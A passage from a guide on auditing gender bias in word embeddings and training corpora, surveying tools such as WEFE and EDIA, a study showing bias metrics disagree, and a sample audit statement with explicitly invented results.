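No widely available tool carries out the whole audit, and most tools work only on vectors. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python library with six bias measures, including WEAT and RIPA, and five debiasing methods, including hard debiasing and Double-Hard Debias. The library makes the vector half of an audit easy to repeat, but it does not provide corpus counts. *WordBias* (2021) presents a visual tool for exploring associations with combined groups, such as rich white women. *VERB* (2021) presents a visual tool that shows users how a debiasing method moves the vectors.

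For the corpus, Hugging Face's *Introducing the 🤗 Data Measurements Tool* describes a program that calculates normalised PMI between words for gender or sexual orientation and other words in a dataset. The company released it as an early test version. In September 2025, the *data-measurements-tool* page showed a build error, so an auditor shouldn't count on the hosted copy.

EDIA, the tool that Alonso Alemany and colleagues built after their workshops, comes closest to combining the two views. For a chosen word, it shows how often the word occurs in the training corpus and in each part of it, retrieves passages that contain it, and plots its position among other words in the embedding. Users don't need to know how to program. It has no confidence intervals or equivalence tests, so it is better for investigating the 46 words than for finding them.

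EDIA's default data are in Spanish, and its creators show why a translated word list can mislead. Of the 16 words they compared, eight leaned female in English but only five did in Spanish. The list's Spanish word for "nurse" was "enfermero", which is grammatically masculine. In a longer paper, *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing*, Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2022) argue that describing how discrimination appears in language helps more than refining the metrics. That is persuasive for passage review, but reading alone can't establish how common a pattern is.

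An auditor can use WEFE for the vectors, a short script for the counts and their intervals, and EDIA or a plain text search for the passages. A spreadsheet with one row per word and source is enough to combine the results.

### Combining measures without merging them

*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) provides evidence for using several tests. The study measured stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in nine small language models, each in its original form and in two debiased versions, using two tests based on the same list of stereotypes. One test checked whether a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence about another group. The other, which required further training the model, checked whether it inferred a stereotype from a person's identity, for example that someone is "sinful" because they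 are LGBTQ+.

The scores hardly agreed in the comparison of BERT and RoBERTa models, where one test's scores explained at most 33% of the variation in the other's. Debiasing one version of BERT with news text moved its first score from 70.7 to 58.5, closer to the neutral value of 50, but raised its second score from 63.2 to 79.5. Felkner and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of test with tests of the finished system.

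Their models were not word vectors, and were small even for 2025. The recommendation still applies to word vectors because there, too, a debiasing method can improve one measure and leave another unchanged or worse. The auditor should report the results side by side. Averaging the vector score and the usage ratio into one number would make the text look more even than it is, because of the 200 guaranteed zeros. Using several measures also creates several chances to find a flattering one, so the auditor has to name them all before starting and report them all afterwards.

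### A model audit statement

A short public statement should let a reader see what passed, what failed and what remains unknown. The full word list, settings and counts can go in an appendix. For the invented company, with equally invented results from the recovery and system tests, it could read:

> In November 2026, the audit team tested 200 preselected words in version 3 of the debiased file. All had an absolute cosine below 0.01 with the listed gender direction, as the edit guarantees. In the training text, 94 words occurred at similar rates near female and male words (90% interval for the ratio within 0.80–1.25), 46 were skewed beyond that range, and 60 had too little text to judge. Only those 94 words are neutral on both measures. A classifier recovered the gender lean of held-out words with 87% accuracy (chance is 50%). The ranking system scored men 0.03 higher on average (95% interval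 0.01–0.05).
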